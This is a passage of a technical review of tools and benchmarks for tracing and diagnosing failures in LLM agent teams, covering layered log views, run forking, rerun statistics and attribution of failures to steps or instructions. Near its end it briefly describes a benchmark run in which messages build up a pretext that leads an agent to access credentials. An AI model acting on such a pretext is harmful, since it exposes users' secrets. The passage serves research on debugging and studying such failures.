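| 1 | Find the article | Completed | WebSurfer | Made progress |
| 1 | Read its first table | Failed | WebSurfer, FileSurfer | No progress after two attempts |
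| 2 | Look for another copy | Completed | WebSurfer | Made progress |
| 2 | Count the questions in the table | Not started | None | None |

A warning icon between two plans marks the point where the earlier one got stuck. Hovering over it shows the orchestrator's explanation of the failure and the changes it intends to make. Actions that a later plan affects or revises carry an "updated" tag. With these markers, the user doesn't have to reconstruct the sequence of plans from the log.

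The progress column groups consecutive operations that moved the task forward and separates them from stretches in which nothing improved. Clicking a group opens the middle level, a list of its operations. The list shows the instructions the orchestrator sent and, for each of the other agents' operations, the type and a short version of the result. Clicking an operation opens its original log entry, so the user can check the summary against it. Filters can also collect related operations from different plans, such as everything one agent did.

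Twelve developers who had built agent teams for research tested DiLLS. Three had also worked on such projects in industry. The researchers ran Magentic-One on 50 questions from GAIA and selected four runs with wrong answers. Each developer spent 20 minutes on one run in DiLLS and 20 minutes on another in a reduced version that replaced the layered views with a chronological log.

| Measure | DiLLS | Chronological log |
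|---|---|---|
| Failures found per person | 3.67 | 2.25 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 4.50 | 3.42 |
| Failures reported by all three people who examined a run | 58% | 20% |
| Failures reported by only one of the three | 17% | 50% |

The differences in failures found and in confidence were statistically significant. DiLLS helped most with bad plans and with steps the team had skipped. A person has to compare what the agents planned with what they did to notice either, and one participant complained that this took constant scrolling in the log. Another had never realised that agents could skip a step.

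Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth, or agreed list of the real failures in each run. They asked participants to support each finding with evidence, but some of the failures behind the 3.67 figure may still not have been real. No one tested a diagnosis by editing an instruction and running the team again.

The agreement between participants is also weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone who examined a run in DiLLS saw the same labels, such as "failed" and "no progress". A wrong label could lead all three people to the same wrong conclusion and make them more confident in it.

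One participant did find a wrong label. After the team revised its plan, the agents found the article's web address but failed to get the information from it, just as they had before, yet the system counted this as progress. She opened the details, concluded that the agents hadn't considered everything they had learned under the earlier plans, and suggested tracking progress across the whole run.

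She caught the mistake because she compared the two plans and read the details. A user who filtered the table to show only operations without progress would have missed it. *From Watching to Steering* interviewed 12 users of coding agents, who were wary of summaries for similar reasons. They questioned whether agent-written accounts were reliable and preferred displays based on actions they could observe.

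The middle level of DiLLS may be the most useful for tracing, because it shows the orchestrator's instructions next to the results. One of the four types of failure in the study was an instruction that was unclear or sent to the wrong agent. But DiLLS doesn't connect these instructions to the user's words or to the orchestrator's system prompt. It is also limited to teams with an orchestrator. In other teams, Sheng and colleagues suggest, a separate observer agent might have to work out the actions from low-level records, much as the monitor does in Graph of Trace.

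### An agent debate arranged for clinicians

Plans and tool calls mean little to many of the people who have to judge an agent team's work. *Within the MDT Room* (Kuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MDTRoom, an interface for clinicians named after the multidisciplinary team meetings in which medical specialists discuss a difficult case. In MDTRoom, agents playing specialists debate the diagnosis of a rare disease over several rounds, and the clinician chooses which specialists take part.

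The interface arranges the debate around three things that clinicians already work with:

- **Patient data:** each symptom or test result has badges showing which agents relied on it and for which diagnosis.
- **Opinions:** each specialist has a card for every round, which shows its current diagnosis and whether it has changed its mind.
- **Conflicts:** a list separates active disagreements from resolved ones, and selecting a disagreement highlights the disputed data and the relevant messages.

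A clinician can also send a correction to particular agents. Their answers form a new round, and the earlier rounds remain available for comparison.

Twelve people with clinical backgrounds tested MDTRoom. They were between 20 and 46 years old and had from one to 15 years of experience. Each worked on one case in MDTRoom and another in a version that put the patient information and all the agents' messages in one long transcript. They rated several statements on a scale from 1 to 7:

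| What participants rated | MDTRoom | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Following how opinions changed | 6.17 | 3.75 |
| Understanding how agents used evidence | 5.83 | 3.92 |
| Seeing why conflicts arose and which remained | 5.58 | 3.25 |
| Understanding the reasoning as a whole | 5.33 | 4.75 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis | 5.67 | 5.42 |

The first three differences were large and statistically significant, while the last two could easily be due to chance. Participants found it much easier to follow particular parts of the debate but didn't clearly feel they understood the whole debate better. The small change in confidence isn't necessarily a disadvantage, because a display that reveals disagreement shouldn't always make people surer. One participant said that remaining disagreement makes a clinician think more carefully.

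MDTRoom also changed the order in which people worked. Nine participants said that with the transcript, they read the agents' arguments first and then tried to find the data behind them. In MDTRoom, they started with the highlighted data, formed their own view and then consulted the agents. This could protect them from adopting an agent's mistake, but this can't be confirmed from the study because Kuai and colleagues don't report how many of the working diagnoses participants had to reach were correct. The agents also held a new debate in every session, so participants didn't all judge the same material.

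The badges link an opinion to the patient's data, and the interface also shows the medical literature that the agent used, but the badges don't link to the agent's role description. Suppose a cardiology agent ignores a rash because its role description tells it to consider only the heart. The clinician would see that the agent had no badge on the rash, but wouldn't see the instruction that caused the omission. This may be enough for a clinician, since the immediate remedy is to send the agent a correction. The developer who maintains the role descriptions would need another view.

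### How far each arrangement leads

None of these arrangements links a result to a single clause, but some lead the user to a text that contains the relevant clause.

| Arrangement | Question it answers | Kind of link | Does it reach the specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAgen: flowchart | Which task produced the bad output, and how is it configured? | Declared in the configuration, with recorded events | Yes, to an agent's or task's configuration |
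| Graph of Trace: graph of subtasks | Which earlier work does this subtask depend on? | Inferred by a monitor from agents' reports | No, it stops at a subtask |
| AgentGraph: graph with line references | Which agents, inputs and tools led to this output? | Inferred, with log lines to check | Only if the log contains the instruction |
| AgentTrails: graph of data | Which earlier output did this tool call use? | Close to recorded for exact matches, otherwise inferred | No, it stops at a tool call |
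| Agent ATO: timeline of one agent | In what order did the agent search, read, edit and test? | Recorded order, with no links between texts | No, it stops at a step |
| AgentLens: timeline of a society | Which earlier events may have led to this behaviour? | Recorded for retrieved memories, otherwise inferred | Yes, to the prompt behind a decision |
| DiLLS: layered summaries | Which plan and which step failed? | Inferred from the orchestrator's answers, with the log to check | Partly, to the orchestrator's instructions but not the user's words |
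| MDTRoom: debate by evidence and conflict | What does each opinion rest on, and where do agents disagree? | Inferred from the agents' stated reasoning | No, it stops at an agent and the patient's data |

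## Testing a suspected cause by editing a step and running again

The claim that an instruction caused a bad result is only a hypothesis, even when the instruction certainly reached the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should test that claim. A fork tests it by changing only the suspected text at an earlier point and letting the same agent continue from there.

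Correcting the instruction and running the whole task again is simpler, but other parts of the run can also change. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives three reasons. Models can answer the same prompt differently even at the least random setting, tools read websites and databases that have changed since the first run, and agents may retry a step more or fewer times.

*Repair or Resample?* compared full reruns with forks on 536 failed runs by three kinds of agent team, including Magentic-One. Rerunning the unchanged task from the beginning reproduced the same failure 67.97% of the time. Replaying the recorded steps up to the failure and letting the team continue from there, as in a fork, reproduced it 80.78% of the time. Most replays covered only two or three steps. When they covered nine or more, the gap grew to about 26 percentage points, so forks help most with failures that occur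 late in a long run.

### How AGDebugger forks a run

In the baseball run, the Orchestrator asked WebSurfer to identify the player with the most walks in the 1977 Yankees statistics and give his at bats. WebSurfer misread the table, and the agents often fell back on a famous player from that team. One suspect is the Orchestrator's instruction, which never told WebSurfer to sort the table. A user can test this in AGDebugger as follows:

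1. During the original run, AGDebugger saves a checkpoint of every agent's state before the team processes each message. Each agent's program needs one function for saving its state and another for loading it.
2. The user finds the instruction and edits it in place. One edit from the study by Epperson and colleagues told WebSurfer to "sort the team batting table by walks in decreasing order" and report the at bats in the first row.
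3. AGDebugger opens a new session and loads the state that each agent had at that moment. The two sessions share all earlier messages and checkpoints.
4. The edited message goes back into the queue, and the team continues from there.
5. An overview shows the sessions side by side as columns, with one rectangle per message. A dash marks the fork, and the shared messages are paler. For benchmark questions, a tick or a cross shows whether each session reached the right answer.

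The user can also reset to a message without editing it, which provides the comparison that the test needs. If the team sometimes reaches the correct answer, 519, from the same point with the original wording, then a correct answer after the edit is weaker evidence that the new wording caused it.

Another edit in the study removed the request for the at bats, so WebSurfer only had to find the player. If that worked, the problem was probably that the instruction asked for two things at once. A third edit kept WebSurfer's instruction the same but added a hint to the question itself, suggesting that a Python library might provide old baseball statistics. If the team then answered correctly, the user would know that there was another way to find the answer, but not whether the instruction to WebSurfer had caused the failure.

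The Orchestrator wrote WebSurfer's instruction for this run only, so a lasting fix would still have to go into the standing specification, such as the Orchestrator's system prompt.

### Why the restored state is only approximate

When a user resets the team, WebSurfer returns to the same web address and position on the page. AGDebugger doesn't restore the scripts that were running in the page, and it can't control the website's servers. Epperson and colleagues call this a "good enough" policy and rely on the agents to look at the page again before they continue.

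A website may also respond differently in the second run. In one case in *Repair or Resample?*, Wikipedia's API answered a request normally in the original run but rejected it in the replay with a "too many requests" error. A user who had just edited an instruction could easily have blamed the edit for the error.

Some actions can't be undone. If an agent has sent an email, a run forked from before that point may send another. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's controlled environment as well as its context, and takes earlier model outputs and tool results from the log instead of producing them again. The system can restore a deleted file but can't unsend an email. Chawla and Koul recommend that destructive tools act on a sandbox, an isolated copy, when they run live during a replay.

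Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that even a small omission from a checkpoint can make a restored run behave differently from the original. They used a test environment in which tools fail at random, and replaced the language model with fixed rules so that it couldn't add variation. They then restored identical snapshots of 24 states. Copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, all 24 matched the original run.

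A user would have missed this problem by comparing forks only with each other, or by looking only at the final grade, which was the same every time. It's therefore worth comparing an unedited fork with the original run before testing any edit. If the model runs on a company's servers, an exact match may be impossible, and the user then has to compare how often each outcome occurs.

The fork also has to start before the suspected step takes effect. Suppose a bad instruction led an agent to overwrite a file. If the user corrects the instruction in the agent's history but leaves the damaged file in place, the agent continues from a state that the corrected instruction might never have led to.

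Replaying more steps from the record avoids some of these problems, but a replayed step returns its recorded output even after an edit. Chronicle, the tool by Chawla and Koul, lets developers choose which steps to replay and which to run live. In one of its six test incidents, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 of shares sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. With every step replayed, the test rejected even a corrected trading tool, because the replay returned the recorded sale. With the tool running live on the recorded request, the test rejected the faulty tool and accepted the corrected one, as it did in the other five incidents. The models in these incidents were simulated, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how well it works when a real model's output varies. To test an instruction, the user has to run the model call that receives it live, along with everything that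 depends on the answer.

### What 14 people did with AGDebugger

In the first part of Epperson and colleagues' two-part study, the six people who looked for errors described them equally well with the full tool and the reduced one, though five preferred the full tool.

In the second part, eight other people each tried to steer one failed run to the correct answer. They had 30 minutes and a list of the errors that the first group had found. Of their 24 edits, 14 added more specific instructions, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Only two of the eight people got the agent team to the right answer. Participants rated the ability to reset and edit at 4.9 out of 5, and rated sending new messages and the overview at 4.1 each.

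An edit can fail even when the user has found the right problem. WebSurfer was designed for one task per instruction, but some participants told it to visit three websites before replying. Their plans were reasonable, and a developer who knew the agent could have tested them in smaller steps. Another participant, after several rounds of editing, added "DO NOT GIVE ME A SUMMARY OF THE WHOLE PAGE" to a message. Participants were often unsure whether an edit had changed anything, because its effect might appear several messages later or not at all.

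No participant in the AGDebugger study edited the agents' configuration, although the tool lets users change system prompts and models. Participants seemed worried about breaking agents they didn't fully understand. The study therefore didn't test changes to the standing specification. It shows that people like to test messages, but it doesn't show whether they can use a successful test to write a better system prompt.

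Newer agents have overtaken the ones in this study. At the time, the best team on GAIA's leaderboard averaged only about 35% on the test questions. The share of participants who succeeded is therefore a poor guide to how hard a current team would be to steer, but judging a single edit is still difficult.

### AgentStepper, AgentGUI and VibeTrace

Three tools from 2026 let users change other parts of a run:

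| Tool | What the user can change | Where the run continues |
|---|---|---|
| AGDebugger | Messages between agents, system prompts, models | From a checkpoint, in a new session |
| AgentStepper | Prompts, model responses, tool calls, tool outputs | From a pause in the live run |
| AgentGUI | The current turn, the task definition, system prompts, memory, models, tools | In the current session |
| VibeTrace | The agent's direction, through feedback at an earlier action | From that action, in a new branch |

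***AgentStepper*** (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) adapts the ordinary debugger to coding agents, so that a developer can pause a run and inspect it. By default, the run can pause before and after every model call and tool call. The developer can edit the prompt to test its wording, replace the model's response to see how the agent's program handles it, or replace a tool's output to see how the agent reacts. This helps to distinguish a badly worded instruction from a fault in the software around the model. However, because the edits change the run in progress, the developer needs another run to see what would have happened without them.

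In a study of twelve people, half used AgentStepper and half used ordinary logs. Participants found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts with AgentStepper and 2 of 12 with logs. Their average frustration was 2.4 out of 7 with AgentStepper and 5.4 with logs. The two groups scored nearly the same on questions about what an agent had done, with 67% for AgentStepper and 64% for logs.

These results provide little evidence about editing, because participants worked with recorded runs and couldn't change them. The bugs were also in the agents' programs, not their instructions. In one bug, a tool reported success without applying the agent's change to the code. AgentStepper saves a version of the code after every tool call, so participants could see that nothing had changed. This is good evidence for showing users what a step did as well as what it reported.

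AgentGUI, by Zhao and colleagues, gives users more access to the standing specification. They can interrupt an agent with a new message, or edit the task definition, which the agent reviews after its current turn. They can also change the agent's system prompt, memory, model and tools. AgentGUI can save and restore a session together with its files, so a user could keep a copy from before an edit. Its user study measured only how well people read a run, and Zhao and colleagues leave live steering by people to future work.

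In a test of automated steering, a second model, the manager, checked an agent's files against the task and sent the agent back with comments if something was missing. The test covered four small models, with 50 runs for each. With one check, the completion rate rose from 44% to 78% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 92% to 98% for one with 9 billion. The smaller of these two often used a type of file path that its sandbox rejected, and the manager noticed the missing files. But no group of agents got a second turn without the manager's comments, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra turn.

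**VibeTrace**, the interface in *From Watching to Steering*, lets users correct a run by commenting on part of it, forking it from any earlier action, or giving feedback on the finished result. A fork appears as a new branch beside the original.

Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, five with VibeTrace and five with the logs of OpenCode, the coding agent VibeTrace is built on. They got 95% right with VibeTrace, taking an average of 44.0 seconds per question, and 76% right with the logs, taking 99.7 seconds. Some questions asked for the root cause of a failure, so the study is more relevant to diagnosis than a test of finding files or times would be. But participants only had to pick the cause from the answers offered, and they didn't test it.

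Eight experienced users then worked on coding tasks with the whole system and gave it 85.9 out of 100 for usability. One was building a web application that suggests meals, and the agent chose a visual style without asking. The participant forked the run just before development began, keeping the earlier discussion of features, and told the agent to settle the design first. The agent asked several questions, and the new version suited the participant better.

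VibeTrace then compared the two branches and wrote a "skill", a reusable instruction that the agent can load in later tasks. The skill was to confirm the design with the user before building a front end, and the agent followed it on another project. In effect, VibeTrace made a correction to one run part of the specification for later runs, which nobody did in the AGDebugger study. VibeTrace also records the run and the feedback behind each skill. If the agent later asks about colours when the user just wants a quick draft, the user can trace the question to the skill and then to the original correction.

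The evidence that such skills improve results is weaker. The researchers let the system learn from 30 coding tasks and tested it five times on each of 20 others. The pass rate rose from 65% to 68%, or three more successes in 100 runs, which could easily be chance. The average cost fell by 15.5%. Software, rather than a person, gave the feedback in this experiment, sending fixed sentences depending on whether the code passed the benchmark's tests.

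When an original run failed and its fork passed, the software treated the pair as a lesson. A language model then judged whether the lesson was worth keeping. Nobody reran the fork to see whether it would pass again, so a lesson from a fork that passed by chance could become a permanent instruction.

### Why one successful rerun proves little

A failed run often succeeds on a second attempt without any correction. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied 62 failed runs by single agents in a simulated online shop. They chose these runs because the agents had repeatedly failed the same tasks. Yet when they restored each run at a random step and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Editing an irrelevant word at those steps would have appeared to fix the run about as often.

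Successful runs can also change outcome when repeated. *Repair or Resample?* reports repeating 54 successful runs three times each with nothing changed. For 39 of the 54, at least one repeat failed.

The probability of being misled is easy to calculate if the success rate of the unedited step is known. Call that rate p. If an edit has no effect, the probability that n reruns all succeed is pⁿ:

| Success rate without the edit | One success in one rerun | Five successes in five reruns |
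|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% |

If the unedited step already succeeds half the time, one successful rerun after the edit tells us little, but five out of five would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If the unedited step succeeds 80% of the time, even five out of five is weak evidence, because it would happen by chance about 33% of the time.

Trying several edits makes a lucky success more likely. Suppose the unedited step succeeds 20% of the time, and a user tries five useless edits, running each once. The probability that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Some participants in the AGDebugger study made five edits.

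In practice, the user also has to use reruns to estimate how often the run succeeds without the edit. In one of Canale and Soulis's examples, an agent dealt with a complaint about a late delivery but sent the customer an incomplete email. All five continuations succeeded with a corrected email, compared with one of five with the original. If the edit made no difference and six of the ten continuations were going to succeed anyway, the probability that all five edited ones would be among those six is 5 in 210, or 2.4%. If three of the five continuations with the original email had succeeded, the probability would be 22%, and the user would need more reruns.

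The unedited reruns have to start from the same step as the edited ones. In the same example, another proposed correction changed a refund amount one step before the email. Three of five continuations from that step succeeded with the original action, and none succeeded with the edited one. Without the comparison, a user would conclude that the edit hadn't helped, when it had probably done harm.

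Results of forks from early steps are particularly easy to misread. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that continuing from an early step gives the agent a new chance at every later decision, including the one that caused the failure, so an irrelevant early edit can seem to work. In the AGDebugger study, both successful participants had edited early messages. Epperson and colleagues suggest that a model may give more weight to the earlier messages in a long conversation than to an edited late one. But the early forks also gave the agents more chances to take a different path, and only unedited reruns from the same messages could separate the two explanations.

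Shah proposes a rule for locating the decisive step. The user repeats each step several times without editing it, continues the run each time, and picks the latest step at which repeating it still clearly changes the failure rate. After that step, the outcome is more or less settled. The rule found the right step in an artificial example with a known cause, but Shah hasn't validated it on real failures.

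Unedited reruns will probably become more important as agents improve, because almost any edit will seem to work if the agent usually succeeds on a rerun anyway. Canale and Soulis also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent that solved 92% of its tasks on the first attempt. In 210 attempts, they found only three failures that recurred when the agent started again, and even in those cases the agent succeeded in at least 60% of unedited replays.

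A rerun can also produce a correct answer without correcting the original fault. One task in *Repair or Resample?* was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the agents couldn't get the weather records. In an unedited rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30%, but said they had relied on general historical patterns. They still didn't have the records, so a user should check the step that originally failed as well as the final answer.

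### A procedure for testing one clause

Suppose, in another run of the story example, that Mara and Teo appear in the first draft but not in the revised one. The user suspects the instruction "Make the draft more vivid", because it doesn't tell the agent to keep the characters. With invented results, the test could go like this:

1. Decide what counts as success before running anything. Here, both names must appear in the revised draft, which a simple program can check.
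2. Fork the run just before the revision and repeat it ten times without any edit. The characters survive in four of the ten drafts.
3. Add one clause, "Keep every character who appears in the first draft", and change nothing else.
4. Repeat the edited step ten times from the same checkpoint. The characters survive in nine drafts.
5. Compare the two rates. If the clause had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur about 3% of the time.
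6. Add the clause to the specification, save it as a new version, and run both the old and the new versions from the start several times.

If the user had also removed "more vivid" in step 3, the test wouldn't have shown which change preserved the characters. Any added sentence also makes the prompt longer, which might by itself affect the result. If the answer matters enough to justify ten more reruns, the user can also test a sentence of similar length that has nothing to do with the characters.

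Some failures occur only when two faults are present. If the characters disappear only when one clause asks for a shorter draft and another asks for fewer names, correcting either clause will keep them in the draft, and separate tests will make each clause look fully responsible. If instead either clause alone is enough to remove the characters, correcting only one will change nothing, even though it was a fault. The user would have to test the clauses separately and together to distinguish these cases.

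The runs from the start are necessary because the forks all begin with the same plot and first draft, while a new run may produce a draft that never mentions Mara. The new clause might also make other stories worse by keeping minor characters who should be cut, so it makes sense to include a few tasks that the old specification handled well and to run those more than once too.

With an orchestrator, these runs are the only real test of the user's own words. In the baseball example, the user could add a rule to the Orchestrator's system prompt that when it asks WebSurfer about rankings in a table, it should tell WebSurfer to sort the table first. The team would then answer the baseball question and some similar ones from the start. If sorting had helped in the forks but the new runs were no better, the user should first look at the messages to WebSurfer. If they don't mention sorting, the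 Orchestrator isn't applying the rule, and the rule's wording or position in the prompt needs to change. If they do, something else is stopping the team from reaching the answer.

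## Having a model name the responsible instruction or step

A user can test a suspected clause with a rerun, but must first choose which clause to test, and a long trace leaves too many candidates. A language model can read the trace in seconds and propose one. The proposal is an inferred link, so its value depends on how often such proposals are right.

Researchers have given models two such tasks. Failure attribution means finding the step where a failed run went wrong. Action attribution means finding the text that led an agent to do something, whether or not it was a mistake. In the story example, failure attribution would identify the step in which Mara and Teo disappeared, and action attribution would identify the clause that led the agent to drop them. Most of the research is on failure attribution, although someone who wants to correct the specification needs to find the clause.

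### Finding the step where a run went wrong

The usual test for failure attribution is Who&When, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failed runs on questions from GAIA and a similar benchmark, AssistantBench. An algorithm designed the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps. For each run, a model has to name the responsible agent and the step with the "decisive error".

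An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. With Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one, the condition is:

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that step corrected) = 0

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts. For step accuracy, the model has to name exactly that step.

This definition describes an experiment that the annotators didn't run. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that they inspected logs instead. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, were unsure about 15% to 30% of them, and discussed those until they agreed. If they agreed on the wrong step, a model that names the same step is still scored as correct.

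Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o as the judge. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it flagged a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The results below are for a judge that wasn't given the correct answer to the question, which users often don't have either.

| Method | Right agent, short runs | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, short runs | Right step, Magentic-One |
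|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Halving the log | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

On the short runs, all three methods found the responsible step less often than guessing would. On the Magentic-One runs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the labelled one 43% of the time, although a window of that size covers the shortest runs entirely. Combining two methods raised exact step accuracy on these runs to 12.3%, but used about 149,000 tokens per log, compared with 17,000 for reading the log once.

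*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which the model has to list every error in a trace, with its category and the span where it occurred. The benchmark has 148 structured traces from one team of research agents and one coding agent, with 841 labelled errors. In one trace, for example, the agent prints an entire output although its system instructions limit it to 500 characters. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the total, perhaps partly because the researchers added constraints to the coding agent's prompt to provoke mistakes.

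The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the category and the location right for 18% of errors in the research traces and 5% in the coding traces. For location alone, it scored 55% on the research traces and 24% on the coding traces. Length was part of the problem, since the coding traces averaged about 617,000 tokens and three of the eight models couldn't process them in full.

### Better scores in 2026

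Newer models do much better on Who&When with no special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues prompted five of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of the short runs and 25% to 39% of the Magentic-One runs. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the Magentic-One runs. Judging by the percentages, the test set seems to include only 28 Magentic-One runs, so the best step score on them, 39% for Opus 4.8, probably means 11 correct answers.

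The same study found that small open models contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to pick out the labelled step. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe was right on 48% of the short runs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. Some of that advantage may come from the probe learning where these annotators tend to place the mistake.

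*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) changes what the model reads, selecting steps by working backwards from the final result. It keeps every step by the agent that produced the result. It then adds steps by the agent that last handed work to that agent, if they share names, numbers or other specific text with steps already selected. From the remaining agents, it takes only steps directly linked to those already selected. It replaces repeated passages with references, adds a brief overview of the whole run, and asks a model to name the decisive step in a single call.

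Luo and colleagues tested CoLFA on Who&When and on LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 runs that average 156 steps. With two inexpensive models, CoLFA was 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the best existing method and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. The gain in accuracy is small, but the token savings could make it affordable to check every failed run.

Relying on a fixed model of how errors spread can also mislead. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy in its own comparison, but its method named the right agent less often on some of the longer runs, possibly because it overlooks failures that don't fit its model of how agents influence each other.

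Another approach is to train a model for the task. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that AgenTracer's developers used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. The method in *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) generates no text, which cuts the time by 79% compared with the fastest method that uses a language model. The user gets a step without an explanation and has to read the trace to find out why the software picked it.

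Training labels are a weak point for such methods. AgenTracer regenerates a whole run after adding an error, so the steps before the error can change. Who&When Pro, a later dataset that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss, replays the recorded beginning of a run and then adds a single error. Its 12,326 labels are more trustworthy than labels guessed from a log, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

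Most of these methods, like the diagnosis tool AgentRx, work from the finished run and stop once they have named a step. DoVer then tests its answer in an edited rerun. REFLECT, another tool in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's review, inserts a repair message into the recorded conversation and runs the agent again. It also runs controls with an irrelevant message and with a repair at the wrong step, which helps distinguish a real correction from a lucky rerun.

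When a method names the wrong step, that step may be far from the faulty one. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) measured this distance with a small Qwen model as the judge, and many of the model's guesses on the Magentic-One runs were more than 30 steps away. A user who reads only the steps around such a guess won't find the fault.

### Finding the instruction behind an action

The query-conditioned system of Liu and colleagues comes closer to naming a clause. It takes the history of a run, one action, and a question about that action in ordinary language. It returns the source, which is the point where the basis for the action first took effect, and an evidence chain of the later steps that carried this basis to the action. For questions about rules, the source can be a single sub-policy (a short passage of the system prompt) instead of the whole prompt.

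In one example, an agent for an online shop changes a customer's address, and the question is which policy requirement applied before the change. One candidate says what the agent can help with. Another, the labelled source, requires the agent to list the details of any database update and get the customer's explicit confirmation first. In the evidence chain, the agent promises to confirm the details, the customer gives the new address, the agent repeats it, and the customer says yes.

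Liu and colleagues' system chose the confirmation rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the general passage about what the agent can help with, even though its evidence included the customer's confirmation.

The system ranks the candidates as follows:

1. It uses the question to write an alternative to the action. For a question about rules, the alternative is to defer the action and continue meeting any preconditions.
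2. A small open model reads the history and compares the real action with the alternative. The software measures how strongly the model prefers the real one.
3. The software calculates how sensitive this preference is to each token in the history.
4. It gives more weight to tokens whose meaning is close to the question, then adds up the results for each candidate.

The score of a candidate with n tokens is:

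score = (1/√n) × Σ aᵢ × exp(Rᵢ/τ)

Here aᵢ is the sensitivity to token i, Rᵢ is the token's similarity to the question, and τ controls how much that similarity matters. Dividing by √n reduces the advantage of long passages.

Three small models each rank the candidates. If they agree on the top candidate, it becomes the answer. Otherwise, a fourth model chooses among the candidates that appear in the top three of any ranking. The evidence chain consists of up to four steps between the source and the action, chosen by combining the rankings.

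As baselines, Liu and colleagues gave four commercial models and two small open ones the same question, candidates and history. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strongest of these, about four points behind the system overall. The results for each type of question were much further apart:

| Question | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule was the basis for this action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
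| Which earlier failure led to this action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The first row matters most for tracing an action to a specification. The system was wrong about one time in seven in that row, which is accurate enough to save a lot of reading. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have closed the gap.

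The test was also easier than many real cases. Each question has exactly one labelled source, and the rules come from system prompts that divide neatly into sub-policies, which may not be true of an orchestrator's instructions. Even here, reviewers flagged 17.6% of all questions because another source was also plausible. Without those questions, the system's overall lead over Claude shrank from 4.0 points to 2.5.

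In 73% of its errors on values, the system picked a later mention of the information instead of its origin. In one run, the agent found a ZIP code in an old order and used it to update another order, then the customer's account. When asked where the ZIP code came from, the system pointed to the first update instead of the old order. If a team's orchestrator repeats a user's instruction, a similar method might stop at the repetition, and the user would correct the wrong layer of the specification.

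### Scoring text by its effect on an action

If the acting model's probabilities are available, software can measure how much each piece of text raises the probability of the action. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, do this in two stages. They first reveal the history one component at a time, where a component is a single message, memory, tool result or other step. The gain from component i is:

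gᵢ = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i−1)

A large gain means that the action became much more likely when component i appeared. Within the components that matter most, the software then scores every sentence in two ways:

Drop = log p(action | full text) − log p(action | text without the sentence)

Hold = log p(action | the sentence alone) − log p(action | full text)

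Drop measures whether the action depends on the sentence, and Hold measures whether the sentence is enough by itself. The final score is their sum.

Qian and colleagues tested this on eight runs they designed themselves, using the same Llama model to act and to calculate the scores. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring sentence is the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop "helped me earn $800". The text that swayed the decision was therefore not in the original specification, although rewording the frugality instruction might still help.

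Five people marked the sentences they thought had contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only the sentences that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% when the software only removed one sentence at a time. There were eight runs, so the difference amounts to one run.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger test, with 1,351 runs. Each run has one "primary" component, which is labelled as the root cause of an action or refusal. Some runs with unsafe actions also have an attack chain, which follows a harmful influence through the run, and an execution chain, which lists the steps that carried out the action. In one run, several messages build up a pretext, a later user instruction is the primary cause, and tool calls then lead to the agent accessing credentials.

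Language models drafted and checked the labels, and people reviewed them. Chen and colleagues tried two simple methods, revealing components in order, as in the first stage of Qian and colleagues' method, and removing one component at a time. The table shows how often each method ranked the primary component first:

| Behaviour | Revealing in order | Removing one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the intended task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
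| Taking an unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
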